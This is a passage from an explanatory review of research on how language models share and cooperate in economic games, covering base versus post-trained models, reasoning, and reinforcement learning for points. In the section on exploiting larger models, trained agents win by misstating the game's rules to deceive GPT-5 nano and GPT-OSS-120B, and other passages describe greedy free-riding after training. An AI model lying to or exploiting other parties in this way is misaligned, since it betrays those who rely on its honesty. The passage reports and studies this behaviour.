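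In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, Niszczota and Antoniou (2026) studied what other people expect of such an agent. They asked 2,658 people in Britain and the United States to rate how socially appropriate an action was. Participants could earn a bonus for choosing the most common answer, which encouraged them to report what they thought others would say rather than their own opinions.

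In the first experiment, British participants rated all 11 ways of dividing 10 pounds in whole pounds in a dictator game, from −1 (very inappropriate) to 1 (very appropriate). Some were told that a person had chosen the split, and others that a language model had chosen it on a person's behalf. Both groups rated the even split most appropriate, so people don't seem to think that an agent should be more or less generous than its client.

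But participants rated 8 of the 11 splits as less appropriate when a model made them, including every split that gave the recipient 7 pounds or less. Ratings fell by 0.21 points for a gift of 4 pounds and by 0.20 for an even split. Since the even split was also rated lower, participants may have objected partly to handing the decision to a model at all.

Delegation could also change how much people give when the norm stays the same. In the formula that Niszczota and Antoniou use to explain norms, a player loses utility by falling short of what people consider appropriate. Applied to a sum of 1, with an even split as the norm and a gift of g up to 1/2, this becomes

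U = (1 − g) − gamma·(1/2 − g)²

Gamma measures how much breaking the norm bothers the player. The best gift is 1/2 − 1/(2·gamma), or zero if that is negative. It is 40% of the money when gamma is 5 and 25% when gamma is 2. Someone who feels less responsible for a decision made by an agent may have a lower gamma, and so may prefer the agent to give less than they would give in person.

In the second experiment, American participants judged it no less appropriate for a model to reject an ultimatum game offer on a person's behalf than for the person to reject it. An agent can therefore turn down a poor offer without necessarily offending anyone, even though the rejection costs its client money.

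Participants found it more appropriate for a person to reject an offer from the model than one from another person, but the difference was clear only for offers above half. It is surprising that the difference wasn't clear for low offers, where people might be expected to be especially hard on a machine. Perhaps participants saw a very generous offer from a machine as a mistake, or felt that rejecting it wouldn't hurt anyone's feelings. Either way, an agent's generosity may not win its client much goodwill.

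These ratings describe what onlookers consider appropriate, and onlookers lose nothing when an agent gives away half of its client's money. The client might well prefer a tougher negotiator. To find out, researchers could show people how much each altruism weight is likely to cost them, then let them choose one for an agent that bargains with their money.

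## Whether the tendencies exist before any training on games

Most of the models discussed so far were assistants that had already been through post-training when researchers tested them. Their generosity could come from the human writing in their pretraining data or from post-training. Some apparent generosity could also come from a tendency to pick certain options regardless of their meaning. Comparing assistants with their base models, before either has played a game for reward, can help distinguish these explanations.

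### Three possible sources

If models learn fairness from human text, a base model should already share and cooperate, and it should respond to the details of a game much as people do. In the dictator game, it should give nothing about a third of the time, give half quite often, and give about 28% of the money on average.

If post-training adds fairness, an assistant should be clearly more generous than its own base model. A rise in generosity after supervised fine-tuning would suggest that the example answers caused it, while a rise after preference optimisation would suggest that the cause was the people or models that compared answers.

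Apparent fairness in base models may also be noise. A base model might not treat the prompt as a question about money, and might pick an answer roughly at random. In a game with two options, this gives a cooperation rate of about 50%, which looks generous next to the 37% among people in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas. A habit of picking the first option would give a rate near 100% or near zero. In both cases, changing the payoffs should have little effect on the cooperation rate.

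More than one of these explanations can be true. For example, pretraining on text may give a base model many ways of dividing money, and post-training may then make one of them the default.

### GPT-3 as a dictator

There is little evidence on how base models play the dictator game. Chan and colleagues tested GPT-3's base models alongside "instruct" versions, which OpenAI had post-trained to follow requests. Each question described a situation and offered three splits: one that favoured the recipient, an equal one, and one that favoured the proposer.

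Larger instruct models recommended equal splits more often than smaller ones, but the base models' choices hardly changed with size. If models picked up fairness only by getting better at predicting text, the larger base models should have shown more of it. Chan and colleagues therefore think instruct training plays a crucial role, which favours the explanation that the tendencies come from post-training.

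This evidence is fairly weak. A flat trend shows only that model size made no difference, so base models of every size could have been equally fair. The questions were also short stories. In one, a wealthy man wants to help an old friend in financial trouble, so a generous answer may reflect how friends behave in stories more than how to treat a stranger.

A better test would be to give a recent base model and its post-trained versions the same neutral dictator game and measure the probability of every gift from 0 to 100. A base model that had learned from accounts of human behaviour should favour 0 and 50. But round numbers are common in text generally, so researchers would also need a control question with a numerical answer that doesn't involve sharing.

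### Cooperation at three stages of training

There is much more evidence on social dilemmas. In *COOPSHIFT*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind *Outraged AI*, tested seven families of small open models, with between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters. They tested each family at three stages: the base model, after supervised fine-tuning, and after preference optimisation or reinforcement learning.

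Copies of the same model played each other for 200 rounds. The prompt showed either the last 2 rounds or the last 40 and said there was a 99% chance of another round. At every stage, the models wrote a rationale before choosing.

Six of the seven games had two options, and in all six the base models cooperated more on average when 40 rounds were visible. The table covers five of these games. Its rates are calculated from Liu and colleagues' results and averaged over the payoffs they tried.

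| Game | Cooperative choice | Base | Fine-tuned | Final stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | Contribute to the pot | 58% | 38% | 37% |
| Shared resource | Take less | 65% | 31% | 23% |
| Donation | Pay to benefit two others | 54% | 14% | 10% |
| Volunteering | Do a job that needs one person | 76% | 47% | 40% |
| Joint project | Join, though it fails if too few do | 87% | 76% | 78% |

The base models' cooperation could be mostly noise, because their average rate was only a little above 50% and barely changed with the payoffs. In the public goods game, it fell only from 59.8% to 57.2% when the net cost of contributing a dollar rose from 20 cents to 60 cents, while the fine-tuned models' rate fell by about 10 percentage points. The results are therefore weak evidence that models learn to cooperate from human text and that post-training removes much of the habit.

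The averages also combine very different base models, so the next table shows each one separately, again with 40 visible rounds. The last column gives the average claim in the traveller's dilemma, on a scale from 0 (the lowest allowed) to 100 (the highest). In this game, two players each claim an amount of money and both receive the lower of the two claims. The player who claimed less also gets a bonus, and the player who claimed more pays a penalty. Each player gains by claiming slightly less than the other, but both do best if both claim a lot.

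| Base model | Public goods | Donation | Volunteering | Joint project | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99% | 4 |
| DeepSeekMath | 99% | 96% | 97% | 99% | 32 |
| Llama 3.1 | 98% | 89% | 98% | 99% | 27 |
| Mistral | 48% | 48% | 51% | 73% | 32 |
| InternLM2 | 37% | 42% | 36% | 41% | 37 |
| Qwen3 | 16% | 1% | 91% | 100% | 58 |
| OLMo 3 | 10% | 2% | 57% | 96% | 86 |

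Mistral and InternLM2 chose each option roughly half the time, except that Mistral usually joined the project. SmolLM2, DeepSeekMath and Llama 3.1 almost always cooperated in these four games, but this may not reflect strong altruism. A cooperative player should also make high claims in the traveller's dilemma, and SmolLM2's were close to the minimum. A model that always picked the first option would produce this pattern if the prompts listed the lowest claim first in the traveller's dilemma and cooperation first in the other games. Liu and colleagues don't mention shuffling the options, so this remains possible.

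Two other features of the experiment could turn a slight bias into near-total cooperation. Base models are good at continuing patterns, so after several rounds of the same choice they are likely to repeat it. Liu and colleagues also used common sampling settings that discard unlikely tokens. Under these settings, a model choosing between two options will normally pick the same one every time if it gives that option a probability of about 73%.

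The choices of Qwen3 and OLMo 3 are harder to explain as noise. Both models almost never made donations, which always cost the donor money in the current round, but nearly always joined the project, which pays off for a selfish player who expects the others to join. OLMo 3's volunteering rate fell from 83% to 30% as the cost rose from one-eighth of the benefit to seven-eighths. These two base models therefore seem to take payoffs into account. But they also cooperated least in the public goods and donation games, so if they learned anything from human text, it seems to be strategy more than generosity.

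The three models that nearly always cooperated also account for all of the average decline in the public goods game. Cooperation rose in each of the other four families, from an average of 28% in the base models to 47% at the final stage, which supports the post-training explanation. However, average cooperation in the same four families fell from 45% to 25% in the shared-resource game and from 23% to 13% in the donation game. Claims in the traveller's dilemma rose with post-training, from about 40 across all seven base models to 67 after fine-tuning and 62 at the final stage. Post-training changed how the models played, but it didn't make them consistently more cooperative or more selfish across the games.

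### A longer memory

Liu and colleagues mainly studied how models' behavior changes when they can see more past rounds. Going from 2 visible rounds to 40 lowered average cooperation in the six two-option games by about 1 point for base models, 8 points after supervised fine-tuning and 11 points at the final stage. The decline was larger than the base model's in six of the seven families, all except InternLM2. Most of the change came with supervised fine-tuning, and the small further decline after that could be due to chance.

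This doesn't necessarily mean that post-training makes models less kind. Suppose a model cooperates with cooperators and punishes defectors. If it is shown only the last two rounds, a defection soon drops out of its history and it can start cooperating again. With a 40-round history, a single defection remains for 40 rounds, and two such players may keep punishing each other. Cooperation in human public goods games also declines partly because people contribute slightly less than they expect others to.

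The small effect on base models is weak evidence that they forgive. SmolLM2's base model almost always cooperated with both amounts of history, so it rarely had a defection to respond to. A model that chooses at random would also show no effect.

To compare models on the same history, Liu and colleagues showed or hid records from earlier public goods games, but only for the two post-trained stages. When the prompt described the current round as the last one, showing the record lowered contributions by an average of about 16 points after supervised fine-tuning and 12 points at the final stage, though the effect varied a lot between model families. A selfish player would ignore the record here, and so would a linear altruist, since the effect of each contribution doesn't depend on what the others do. The drop is more consistent with reciprocity, or with inequity aversion if the model uses the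 record to predict the others' contributions.

Some of the cooperation was strategic, especially after post-training. In a separate test with identical records, Liu and colleagues compared prompts that described the round as final with prompts that gave a 99% chance of another. In the shared-resource game, the prospect of another round raised cooperation by 6 points for base models, 14 after supervised fine-tuning and 25 after the final training stage. A player that valued the others' payoffs for their own sake would have less reason to cooperate more when another round was likely.

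### One-shot choices

One-shot games are closer to the dictator game because the model has no earlier moves to copy and no later rounds to consider. For these games, Liu and colleagues mostly compare the two post-trained stages. In the public goods game, models at the final stage cooperated more than fine-tuned ones, by 8.6 points on average. In the other two-option games, the average difference ranged from −3.9 to +3.5 points, and its direction varied between model families. If human preferences were the main source of generosity, we would expect a clearer increase at the final stage.

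The researchers report one-shot rates for one model family, Nemotron-Cascade, at every stage from the Qwen3 base model through six rounds of post-training. The table gives averages over the six two-option games.

| After this stage | One-shot | 200 rounds, 40 visible |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining (base model) | 58% | 54% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39% | 46% |
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | 51% | 39% |
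| Instruction-following training | 66% | 56% |
| Maths training | 63% | 58% |
| Code training | 60% | 56% |
| Software-engineering training | 60% | 54% |

The base model's one-shot choices again look random. Its rate was not far from 50%, and it did not clearly respond to payoffs in the five games where Liu and colleagues measured this. Qwen3 played more sensibly in the repeated games, perhaps because it had a record of how many points each choice had earned.

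Human feedback raised one-shot cooperation by about 12 points, which fits the idea that raters favour cooperative answers, but this only partly reversed the fall after supervised fine-tuning. The biggest rise came with instruction-following training, which rewarded the model for obeying explicit constraints on its responses. After this training, cooperation also depended less on the payoffs. With 40 visible rounds, moving from the most to the least favourable payoffs lowered cooperation by less than 1 point, compared with about 13 points before. A model can therefore become more cooperative through training that isn't about fairness, possibly by becoming less sensitive to what it gives up by cooperating.

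### Predicting people is different from playing

Base models couldn't predict what people do if their output were only noise. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, tested whether they can, using 120 pairs of base and post-trained models and 10,050 human decisions. The decisions came from bargaining, persuasion and price negotiation in GLEE, the benchmark described earlier, and from two repeated games, including the prisoner's dilemma.

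Shapira and colleagues had the models predict people's choices rather than play the games themselves. They gave each model the rules and the record of a person's game up to a decision, then measured the probabilities of words such as "accept" and "reject" coming next. They scored each model by the correlation between these probabilities and what people chose.

Base models predicted people's behavior better in 213 comparisons, and post-trained models did in 22. Prompt format doesn't explain this result, because the base models still won by about five to one when both models in a pair received the same format. Their advantage also grew with model size.

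The result reversed when there were no earlier rounds to draw on. Post-trained models won 57 to 14 at predicting one-shot games with two players and two options each, and 62 to 28 at predicting choices between lotteries. They also did better at predicting the first round of the longer games. In bargaining, for example, they won 61 to 32 in round one but lost 4 to 82 from round two onwards.

Shapira and colleagues conclude that post-training gives models a "normative" bias towards how people should behave rather than how they do. People bluff, retaliate and hold grudges, especially once they have a history with someone. Raters may disapprove of such behaviour, so training on their preferences could make a model predict it less often.

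However, "normative" can mean two things here. Raters may approve of cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma, while in game theory a selfish player should defect. In the one-shot games, the post-trained models' predictions correlated more strongly with the Nash equilibrium (0.41 on average) than the base models' did (0.28). This shows that post-training moved the predictions towards textbook game theory, but it doesn't show a move towards fairness.

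A model can also predict people's generosity without being generous itself. Suppose 20% of people accept an offer of $10 out of $100, 60% accept $30, and all of them accept $50. If a model gives acceptance probabilities of 5%, 15% and 25%, these correlate perfectly with the human rates, because correlation measures only whether two sets of numbers rise and fall together. If the model played by sampling from those probabilities, it would reject an even split three times out of four.

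Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, used a score that avoids this problem. The score is based on the probability the model gave to the person's actual response, so a model scores badly if its probabilities are all too low, even if they rise and fall correctly. They applied it to about 26 million responses from 208,021 people in hundreds of psychology experiments.

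Post-training made models worse at predicting people in this test too. The average effects were small, at 0.11 standard deviations for instruction-tuned models and 0.14 for reasoning models, but they were larger in newer models. For instruction-tuned versions of Qwen, the effect grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even as the base models improved. The experiments range from recognising words to making decisions, so the results aren't specific to sharing.

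Together, the two studies support the view that base models learn a good deal about human behaviour from text, including how people treat those who have treated them well or badly. This is hard to reconcile with the near-random play of InternLM2 and Mistral in Liu and colleagues' games. One reason for the difference may be that Shapira and colleagues left out pairs in which either model gave the decision words too little probability, or in which neither model predicted people reasonably well. Their pairs also included much larger models. Another possible reason is that a record of a real person's choices contains clues about that person. When a base model plays a copy of itself, the record contains only the models' own earlier choices, which provide no such clues.

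### Reasoning lowers giving

Writing out reasoning before answering can change a model's generosity without any change to its weights. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, had GPT-4o play a one-shot public goods game 100 times per condition. It contributed in 96% of games when it answered directly and in 33% when it first wrote 15 steps of reasoning. Five or six steps produced most of the drop. Asking the model to reflect on its first answer and respond again had a similar effect.

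They then compared four ordinary models with reasoning versions from the same developers. The table lists the results without reasoning, followed by those with reasoning.

| Models | Dictator gift | Cooperation, prisoner's dilemma | Cooperation, public goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, o1 | 50%, 42% | 95%, 16% | 96%, 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Flash Thinking | 47%, 30% | 96%, 3% | 100%, 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3, R1 | 49%, 28% | 3%, 0% | 23%, 0% |
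| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended thinking | 41%, 32% | 100%, 96% | 99%, 93% |

The reasoning versions gave less in all four cases, but still more than a purely selfish player would. OpenAI's o1 gave nothing in 16% of its games, and the average and spread of its gifts are what we would see if it gave exactly half in all the others. So reasoning seems to have switched o1 from giving half to giving nothing in a minority of games and left the rest unchanged.

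R1's average gift of 27.6% is almost the same as the human average, but its gifts varied far less than people's do. R1 may have recalled the average from published experiments, much as it cited typical ultimatum offers in Polachek and colleagues' study. R1 gave nothing as a dictator in that study, so giving about 28% isn't a fixed preference.

Extended thinking lowered Claude's gifts by about a fifth but hardly affected its cooperation. In Li and Shirado's prisoner's dilemma, giving up 100 points earns the partner 200, so a linear altruist, who values each of the partner's points *a* times as much as their own, cooperates if *a* is above 1/2. The same player gives nothing in the dictator game unless *a* is at least 1. A model that reasons carefully about payoffs could therefore keep cooperating while giving less.

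Reasoning also lowered what groups earned over repeated rounds. Li and Shirado had groups of four play a public goods game for ten rounds. Groups of only GPT-4o earned 3,932 points on average, while groups of only o1, a reasoning model, earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding, but GPT-4o then cooperated less. The more o1 players a group had, the less it earned overall.

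Li and Shirado suggest that developers' use of human feedback taught the models to give spontaneously. They add that reasoning techniques, which have roots in programs built to win at poker, may have carried over a zero-sum way of thinking. Their experiment tests neither idea, because it includes no base models and no training on games. A simpler explanation for the drop in giving is that working through the payoffs shows that keeping the money pays more. Similarly, Chan and colleagues found that telling GPT-3 to act as a game theorist reduced both equal splits and cooperation. The model could have learned that style of answer from textbooks.

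Reasoning complicates the comparison between base models and assistants. Liu and colleagues had models write a rationale at every stage, but a base model's rationale may have little effect on its choice, while a post-trained model may use its rationale to work out that defecting gives it a higher payoff. Some of the fall in cooperation after supervised fine-tuning could then come from better reasoning rather than less concern for others. Testing every stage with and without a rationale would help separate these explanations. If post-training mainly improved reasoning, the gap between base and post-trained models should shrink when neither writes a rationale.

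## What happens when models are trained to win

When a developer rewards a usually cooperative model for scoring as many points as it can, the model may soon stop cooperating, or it may hardly change. Much depends on its starting policy (how it plays at the first step of training) and on whether defecting earns more points than cooperating against the opponents it meets.

### Why the starting policy matters

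Reinforcement learning strengthens only what a model already tries. Suppose a model cooperates with probability p and otherwise defects. Cooperating earns C points on average and defecting earns D, so the model's average payoff is p·C + (1 − p)·D. The model's tendency to cooperate can be written as the logarithm of its odds, s = ln(p/(1 − p)). Raising s slightly changes the average payoff at the rate

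p·(1 − p)·(C − D)

The simplest training method, policy gradient, changes s in proportion to this rate. The factor p·(1 − p) is 0.25 when the model cooperates half the time and 0.0099 when it cooperates 99% of the time. With the same payoffs, the second model learns about 25 times more slowly, because it rarely defects and training has few chances to reward defection.

The table shows how this delay grows. The last column lists how long each model takes to fall to 50% cooperation if defecting always scores higher than cooperating by the same amount.

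| Starting cooperation | Initial speed, relative to a 50% start | Time to reach 50%, relative to a 90% start |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.36 | 1 |
| 99% | 0.04 | 8 |
| 99.9% | 0.004 | 76 |

A batch of 128 two-player games with ten rounds each contains 2,560 choices. A model that cooperates 99% of the time defects in about 26 of them. If it defects only once in a million choices, a defection occurs about once in 390 batches, and training may end before the model learns anything from defecting.

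The real delay may be shorter than the formula implies. Many developers use Adam, an update rule that divides each step by the recent size of the gradients, so small gradients can still produce sizeable steps.

A slow start only delays the change, unless something holds the model near its starting policy. Developers often add a penalty for this purpose. The model then maximises its average payoff minus tau times its distance from the starting policy, where the usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. At the best policy, the gain from defecting slightly more often exactly equals the extra penalty, which gives

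final odds of defecting = starting odds of defecting × exp(gap/tau)

Here, the gap is the payoff for defecting minus the payoff for cooperating. The next table shows how often a model defects after training when the gap is 1.

| Tau | Started at 1% defection | Started at 50% defection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 73% |
| 0.5 | 7% | 88% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 99% |
| 0.1 | 99.6% | Over 99.9% |

A model that starts with 99 to 1 odds in favour of cooperating ends up defecting more than half the time if exp(1/tau) is above 99, which means the penalty strength tau is below about 0.22. With a stronger penalty, the model remains mostly cooperative however long training lasts.

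In a repeated game, the gap also depends on how the opponent reacts. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs used earlier, a player gains 2 points each time it defects against someone who always cooperates. Against an opponent who copies the player's last move, a single defection still gains 2 points but loses 3 in the next round. If the training method values the next round at 90% of the current one, that loss counts as 2.7 points and outweighs the gain, except near the end of the game. Two models that each cooperate 99% of the time with copies of themselves could therefore develop in opposite directions if only one of them retaliates.

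### Measured starting points

Even before models are trained on games, some cooperate far more than others. Affonso found rates from 1.5% to 71.5% in the prisoner's dilemma. *The Memory Curse* (2026) reports much higher rates for models that answered without reasoning first. Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-4-Scout cooperated at least 99.9% of the time, however many past rounds they could see. GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 87% of the time when it could see no past rounds, 99% when it could see one, and 25% when it could see 80.

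By contrast, *CoopEval* (2026) found that without contracts or other mechanisms to support cooperation, current models defected in four social dilemmas, most often 100% of the time. The models' answers hardly ever mentioned trust or the welfare of the group. Differences in models, prompts and reasoning could all contribute to this disagreement. A developer who wants to know how a model will respond to training therefore has to measure its cooperation under the training prompt and settings.

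A measured cooperation rate of 100% is also consistent with a range of true rates. A model whose true rate is 99% would cooperate in all 300 of 300 choices about one time in twenty. A model with the same result could also have a true rate of 99.999%, in which case it would learn to defect about a thousand times more slowly than the 99% model.

The same arithmetic applies to teaching cooperation. At GPT-5 Nano's cooperation rate of 1.5%, the factor p·(1 − p) is about 17 times smaller than at 50%, so this model might be slow to learn cooperation even in a game that rewards it.

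### Training for points in social dilemmas

In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) tested whether cooperative habits survive standard reinforcement learning. They took small post-trained models (4 to 8 billion parameters) from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families and trained them further in three social dilemmas. Each model played both sides of each game, and training rewarded each side only for its own points.

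The first game was a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. The researchers removed its name and called the choices A and B so the models would be less likely to recognise the game. In the second game, Split No-Comm, two players divided hats, books and balls without exchanging messages. Each player could see how much both of them valued every item.

In the third game, Trust-and-Split, two players divide ten coins. Each privately receives a hand of rock, paper or scissors. A coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. Each player sends one message, and then both say at the same time how many coins they want. If they ask for more than ten in total, the game divides the coins in proportion to their claims. The players do best over many rounds if they describe their hands honestly and leave all the coins to the player with the winning hand.

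Every model family became greedy in all three games. In the prisoner's dilemma, the models started with higher scores than two players who always defect would get, then drifted down towards that level. In the two splitting games, the Qwen models briefly scored above what greedy play earns before falling back to it, while Llama and Gemma started with low scores and moved straight to greedy play. Those low early scores could reflect confusion about the rules. The prisoner's dilemma is therefore the clearest case of training removing existing cooperation.

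By the end of training, the models were honest but selfish in Trust-and-Split. They told each other their hands truthfully, then both claimed all ten coins. Each got five, so together they earned 55 points when they could have had 100. Even a small concern for the other player's points would have prevented this. Each coin was worth 1 point to one player and 10 to the other, so a linear altruist who valued the coins less would leave them to its partner if its altruism weight, *a*, was above 0.1.

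The penalty formula helps explain why the starting habits didn't protect the models. Piche and colleagues used no such penalty in the prisoner's dilemma, and set tau to only 0.001 in the splitting games, where they also divided the points by 100. In Trust-and-Split, a player with the losing hand gains 5 points by claiming ten coins when its partner also claims ten. After the division, that gain is 0.05, or 50 times tau, so the odds of being greedy would grow by a factor of exp(50), enough to overwhelm any measurable cooperative habit. This calculation is rough, because the training code applies the penalty to each token and the game lasts ten rounds, but the penalty was clearly too weak to matter much.

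In the prisoner's dilemma, the researchers also gave the models a small bonus for less predictable output. The bonus encourages a model to try unlikely actions, which may have helped it find out that defecting earns a higher reward.

Nothing in this training rewarded cooperation or kept the model near its starting policy, so the results don't show that cooperative habits always disappear. A larger tau might have preserved more of them, though it would also have slowed any useful learning.

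### Exploiting larger models

Piche and colleagues also trained an agent against a larger model whose weights stayed fixed. In Trust-and-Split, an agent based on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at first scored worse than GPT-5 nano, but it overtook GPT-5 nano after about 150 training steps and its lead kept growing. A 2026 revision of the paper reports that a trained agent could also exploit GPT-OSS-120B.

The trained agents sometimes won by misstating the rules. An agent might claim that scissors beats rock, say that it therefore had the winning hand, and ask for most of the coins. The larger models accepted this. GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning covered the arithmetic but not the possibility that the other player was lying.

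The lie works only on an opponent that is both gullible and cooperative. In a single round, a selfish player should claim all ten coins whichever hand it has, so a false claim about the hands gives it no reason to ask for less. A cooperative player, or a selfish one hoping for cooperation later, leaves the coins to whoever seems to value them more. Such a player could protect itself by checking the claim against the rules, without becoming less generous.

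This is fairly good evidence that a small amount of training can make a modest model effective at exploiting a stronger one. But the researchers ran the GPT-5 nano experiment only once because of its cost. GPT-OSS-120B also played with its reasoning effort set to low, and more reasoning might have exposed the lie.

### Advantage Alignment

Rewarding both players for their combined score can prevent greedy play. Piche and colleagues trained agents this way in Trust-and-Split, and the agents got the highest possible score when they played each other. But when they played greedy agents, they kept giving the coins away. Training on the combined score is like setting *a* to 1, and it gives the agent no reason to refuse to cooperate with a player who never cooperates in return.

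Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, proposed a method that teaches agents to reciprocate. It changes the credit that training assigns to each action. An action's advantage is how much better it turns out for a player than that player's average result in the same situation. Standard training strengthens actions with a positive advantage for the player who takes them. Advantage Alignment strengthens an action in round t according to

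A1 + beta·gamma·S·A2

A1 is the action's advantage for the player, and A2 is its advantage for the opponent. S is the sum of the player's own advantages in earlier rounds, with older rounds counting for less. Gamma is the discount applied to each round of delay, and beta sets the strength of the extra term.

The product beta·gamma·S works like an altruism weight, except that it changes during the game. It is positive if the earlier rounds went well for the player, so training favours actions that help the opponent, and negative if they went badly, so training favours actions that hurt the opponent. In the first round, S is zero, so only the player's own results count.

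For example, Piche and colleagues used a beta of 0.5 and a gamma of 0.9 in the prisoner's dilemma. If S is 2, the weight is 0.9. A player who cooperates with a cooperator instead of defecting loses 2 points and gives the other player 3, or 0.4 and 0.6 after the researchers' scaling. If we use these differences as the advantages and ignore later rounds, the credit for cooperating is −0.4 + 0.9·0.6 = 0.14, so training makes cooperation more likely. If S is −2, the credit is −0.4 − 0.9·0.6 = −0.94, and training makes cooperation less likely.

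This resembles Rabin's theory of reciprocity, which also multiplies how well a player has been treated by how well it treats the other. But Duque and colleagues start from self-interest. They assume that the opponent tries to maximise its own return and more often chooses actions that are more valuable to it. An agent can then influence the opponent by making mutually beneficial actions more valuable to it. The agent helps its opponent because the opponent should then treat it better later.

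Duque and colleagues first used Advantage Alignment on small neural networks that weren't language models. In the prisoner's dilemma, the networks learned a strategy close to tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. In a game about dividing items, agents with standard training claimed everything, while those trained with Advantage Alignment cooperated with each other and didn't let agents that always defected exploit them.

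Advantage Alignment was also tested on seven agents sharing apple bushes that can die out if the agents eat too much. On a scale where random play scored 0 and an agent trained to exploit the others scored 1, the best Advantage Alignment agent scored 1.63. The next best method scored 0.94. These figures come from the best of ten training runs, so they show what the method can achieve more than what a developer should expect from one run.

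The method also worked on language models in most of Piche and colleagues' experiments. In the prisoner's dilemma, the models learned tit-for-tat, and so lost a little to constant defectors in the first round. In Split No-Comm, they got about 86% of the benefit of full cooperation, but a single defection could make them defect for a long time. In Trust-and-Split, they cooperated with cooperative agents and almost always defected against greedy ones.

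A stronger test was to train a new agent against a fixed Advantage Alignment model. The same kind of training that had taught an earlier agent to exploit GPT-5 nano taught the new one to cooperate, because cooperation was the only way to get a high score against this opponent. Standard training therefore doesn't always produce greed, since the result depends on whether greed scores well against the opponent.

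Advantage Alignment isn't fully reliable, though. Most of the eight training runs per game went well, but two runs in each splitting game ended at the greedy level and one run in the prisoner's dilemma was unstable. In the runs that did poorly, the models' language eventually deteriorated and they often failed to follow the required format. The models also tend to become greedy if beta is too small, while too large a beta lets them increase the extra term by doing badly themselves, since the product of two negative advantages is positive.

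The starting policy may matter too. Duque and colleagues prove that the extra term has no effect once the players have reached a Nash equilibrium. Constant defection by both players is an equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma, so the method doesn't push agents out of it once they have settled there. To keep training from getting stuck, Piche and colleagues had the model play half of its games against earlier versions of itself. This variety alone wasn't enough, since agents still failed to learn to cooperate when beta was zero.

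In a two-player zero-sum game, A2 is always −A1, so the credit becomes (1 − beta·gamma·S)·A1. As long as beta·gamma·S is below 1, training favours the same actions as before, as with ordinary altruism.

### An early failure in a strictly competitive game

In 2024, Liao and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 on Deal or No Deal, the item-division game described earlier, with cooperative, semi-competitive and strictly competitive rewards. In each round of training, the model played 500 games against itself. The researchers kept the dialogues that scored above average, trained the model to imitate them, and repeated this up to ten times.

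| | Semi-competitive | Cooperative |
|---|---|---|
| Score against itself, before and after | 0.4, 5.8 | 0.7, 12.1 |
| Score with people, before and best after | 0.8, 4.9 | 4.6, 11.6 |
| Games against itself that ended in agreement, before and after | 6.8%, 96.4% | 6.8%, 91.0% |

Most of the improvement came from reaching more agreements. In semi-competitive games with people, scores did not rise with training among the games that ended in a deal. The trained model still missed many better deals, so it seems to have learned to follow the rules and keep track of the items more than to negotiate. These gains are poor evidence that the model became greedier or more generous.

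Under strict competition, the model learned to reach agreements with itself but didn't improve against GPT-4. In preliminary games with people, it failed to reach a deal about 95% of the time. Liao and colleagues traced this to proposals in which the model listed the items its opponent should get instead of its own.

Suppose two copies of the model agree that player 1 will take a hat and three balls, and player 2 will take two books. Player 1 then submits "two books" and player 2 submits "a hat and three balls". The two proposals cover every item, so the game accepts them, although each player gets what the other was supposed to have. If player 2 were GPT-4, it would correctly submit "two books", so both players would claim the books and the deal would fail.

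The researchers blame the small number of valid agreements at the start. Failed games score zero for both sides, so the model had few successful examples to learn from, and an odd habit in some of them could spread. The researchers had to add agreements that scored zero to the training data. They conclude that self-play works only if the initial model has a good chance of succeeding in the intended way. Mixtral 8x7B and Llama 2 70B had too few successful games to improve even in the first round of training.

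Altruism is an unlikely explanation. Concern for the opponent's reward wouldn't change how the model plays here, and concern for the value of the opponent's items should have made it more eager to make deals. Neither explains why it would fill in the proposal the wrong way round.

However, the agreement rate is a questionable measure of skill in this version, because two skilled selfish players could often refuse to make a deal. The inverted proposals are better evidence that training went wrong.

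### Zero-sum self-play that works

Later researchers had more success with games in which nearly every match produces a winner. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained models through self-play on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn Poker (a simple form of poker), and a negotiation game. (A different team wrote this paper than wrote *COOPSHIFT* or *Outraged AI*.) The winner received a reward of 1, the loser received −1, and both players received 0 for a draw.

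Self-play has an advantage here that it lacked in Deal or No Deal. Even when two copies of a model play badly, one of them usually wins, so training has some better moves to strengthen. The opponent also improves as the model does. The self-play model kept winning about half of its games against a recent version of itself. A model trained only against Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite went from winning none of its games against that opponent to winning 62.5%, but it gained less on tests of reasoning than the self-play model did.

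Some games favor one role, as tic-tac-toe favors the player who moves first, so Liu and colleagues subtracted the average result for each role from the reward. If the first player averages 0.4, for example, a win counts as 0.6 and a loss as −1.4. Without this correction, the models gradually stopped writing out their reasoning, and their reasoning scores fell.

The table shows how often Qwen models beat Gemini 2.0 Flash. The training didn't include Truth and Deception. The last column is for a post-trained model that hadn't been through this self-play.

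| Game | Base model | Base model after self-play | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 17.5% | 54.3% | 52.7% |
| Kuhn Poker | 21.5% | 53.9% | 48.5% |
| Negotiation | 15.6% | 33.2% | 46.2% |
| Truth and Deception | 49.6% | 84.0% | 75.5% |

The base model's low scores are almost certainly due to incompetence, since a player that chose its moves at random did better at both tic-tac-toe and poker. The post-trained model competed well despite its assistant training, which can make models more generous in other settings. This fits the theory that ordinary altruism makes no difference in zero-sum games, but the table can't confirm it because nobody measured how altruistic these models were.

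*Enhancing Language Agent Strategic Reasoning through Self-Play in Adversarial Games* (2025) compared different kinds of training opponent across six games and found that copies of the model being trained worked best.

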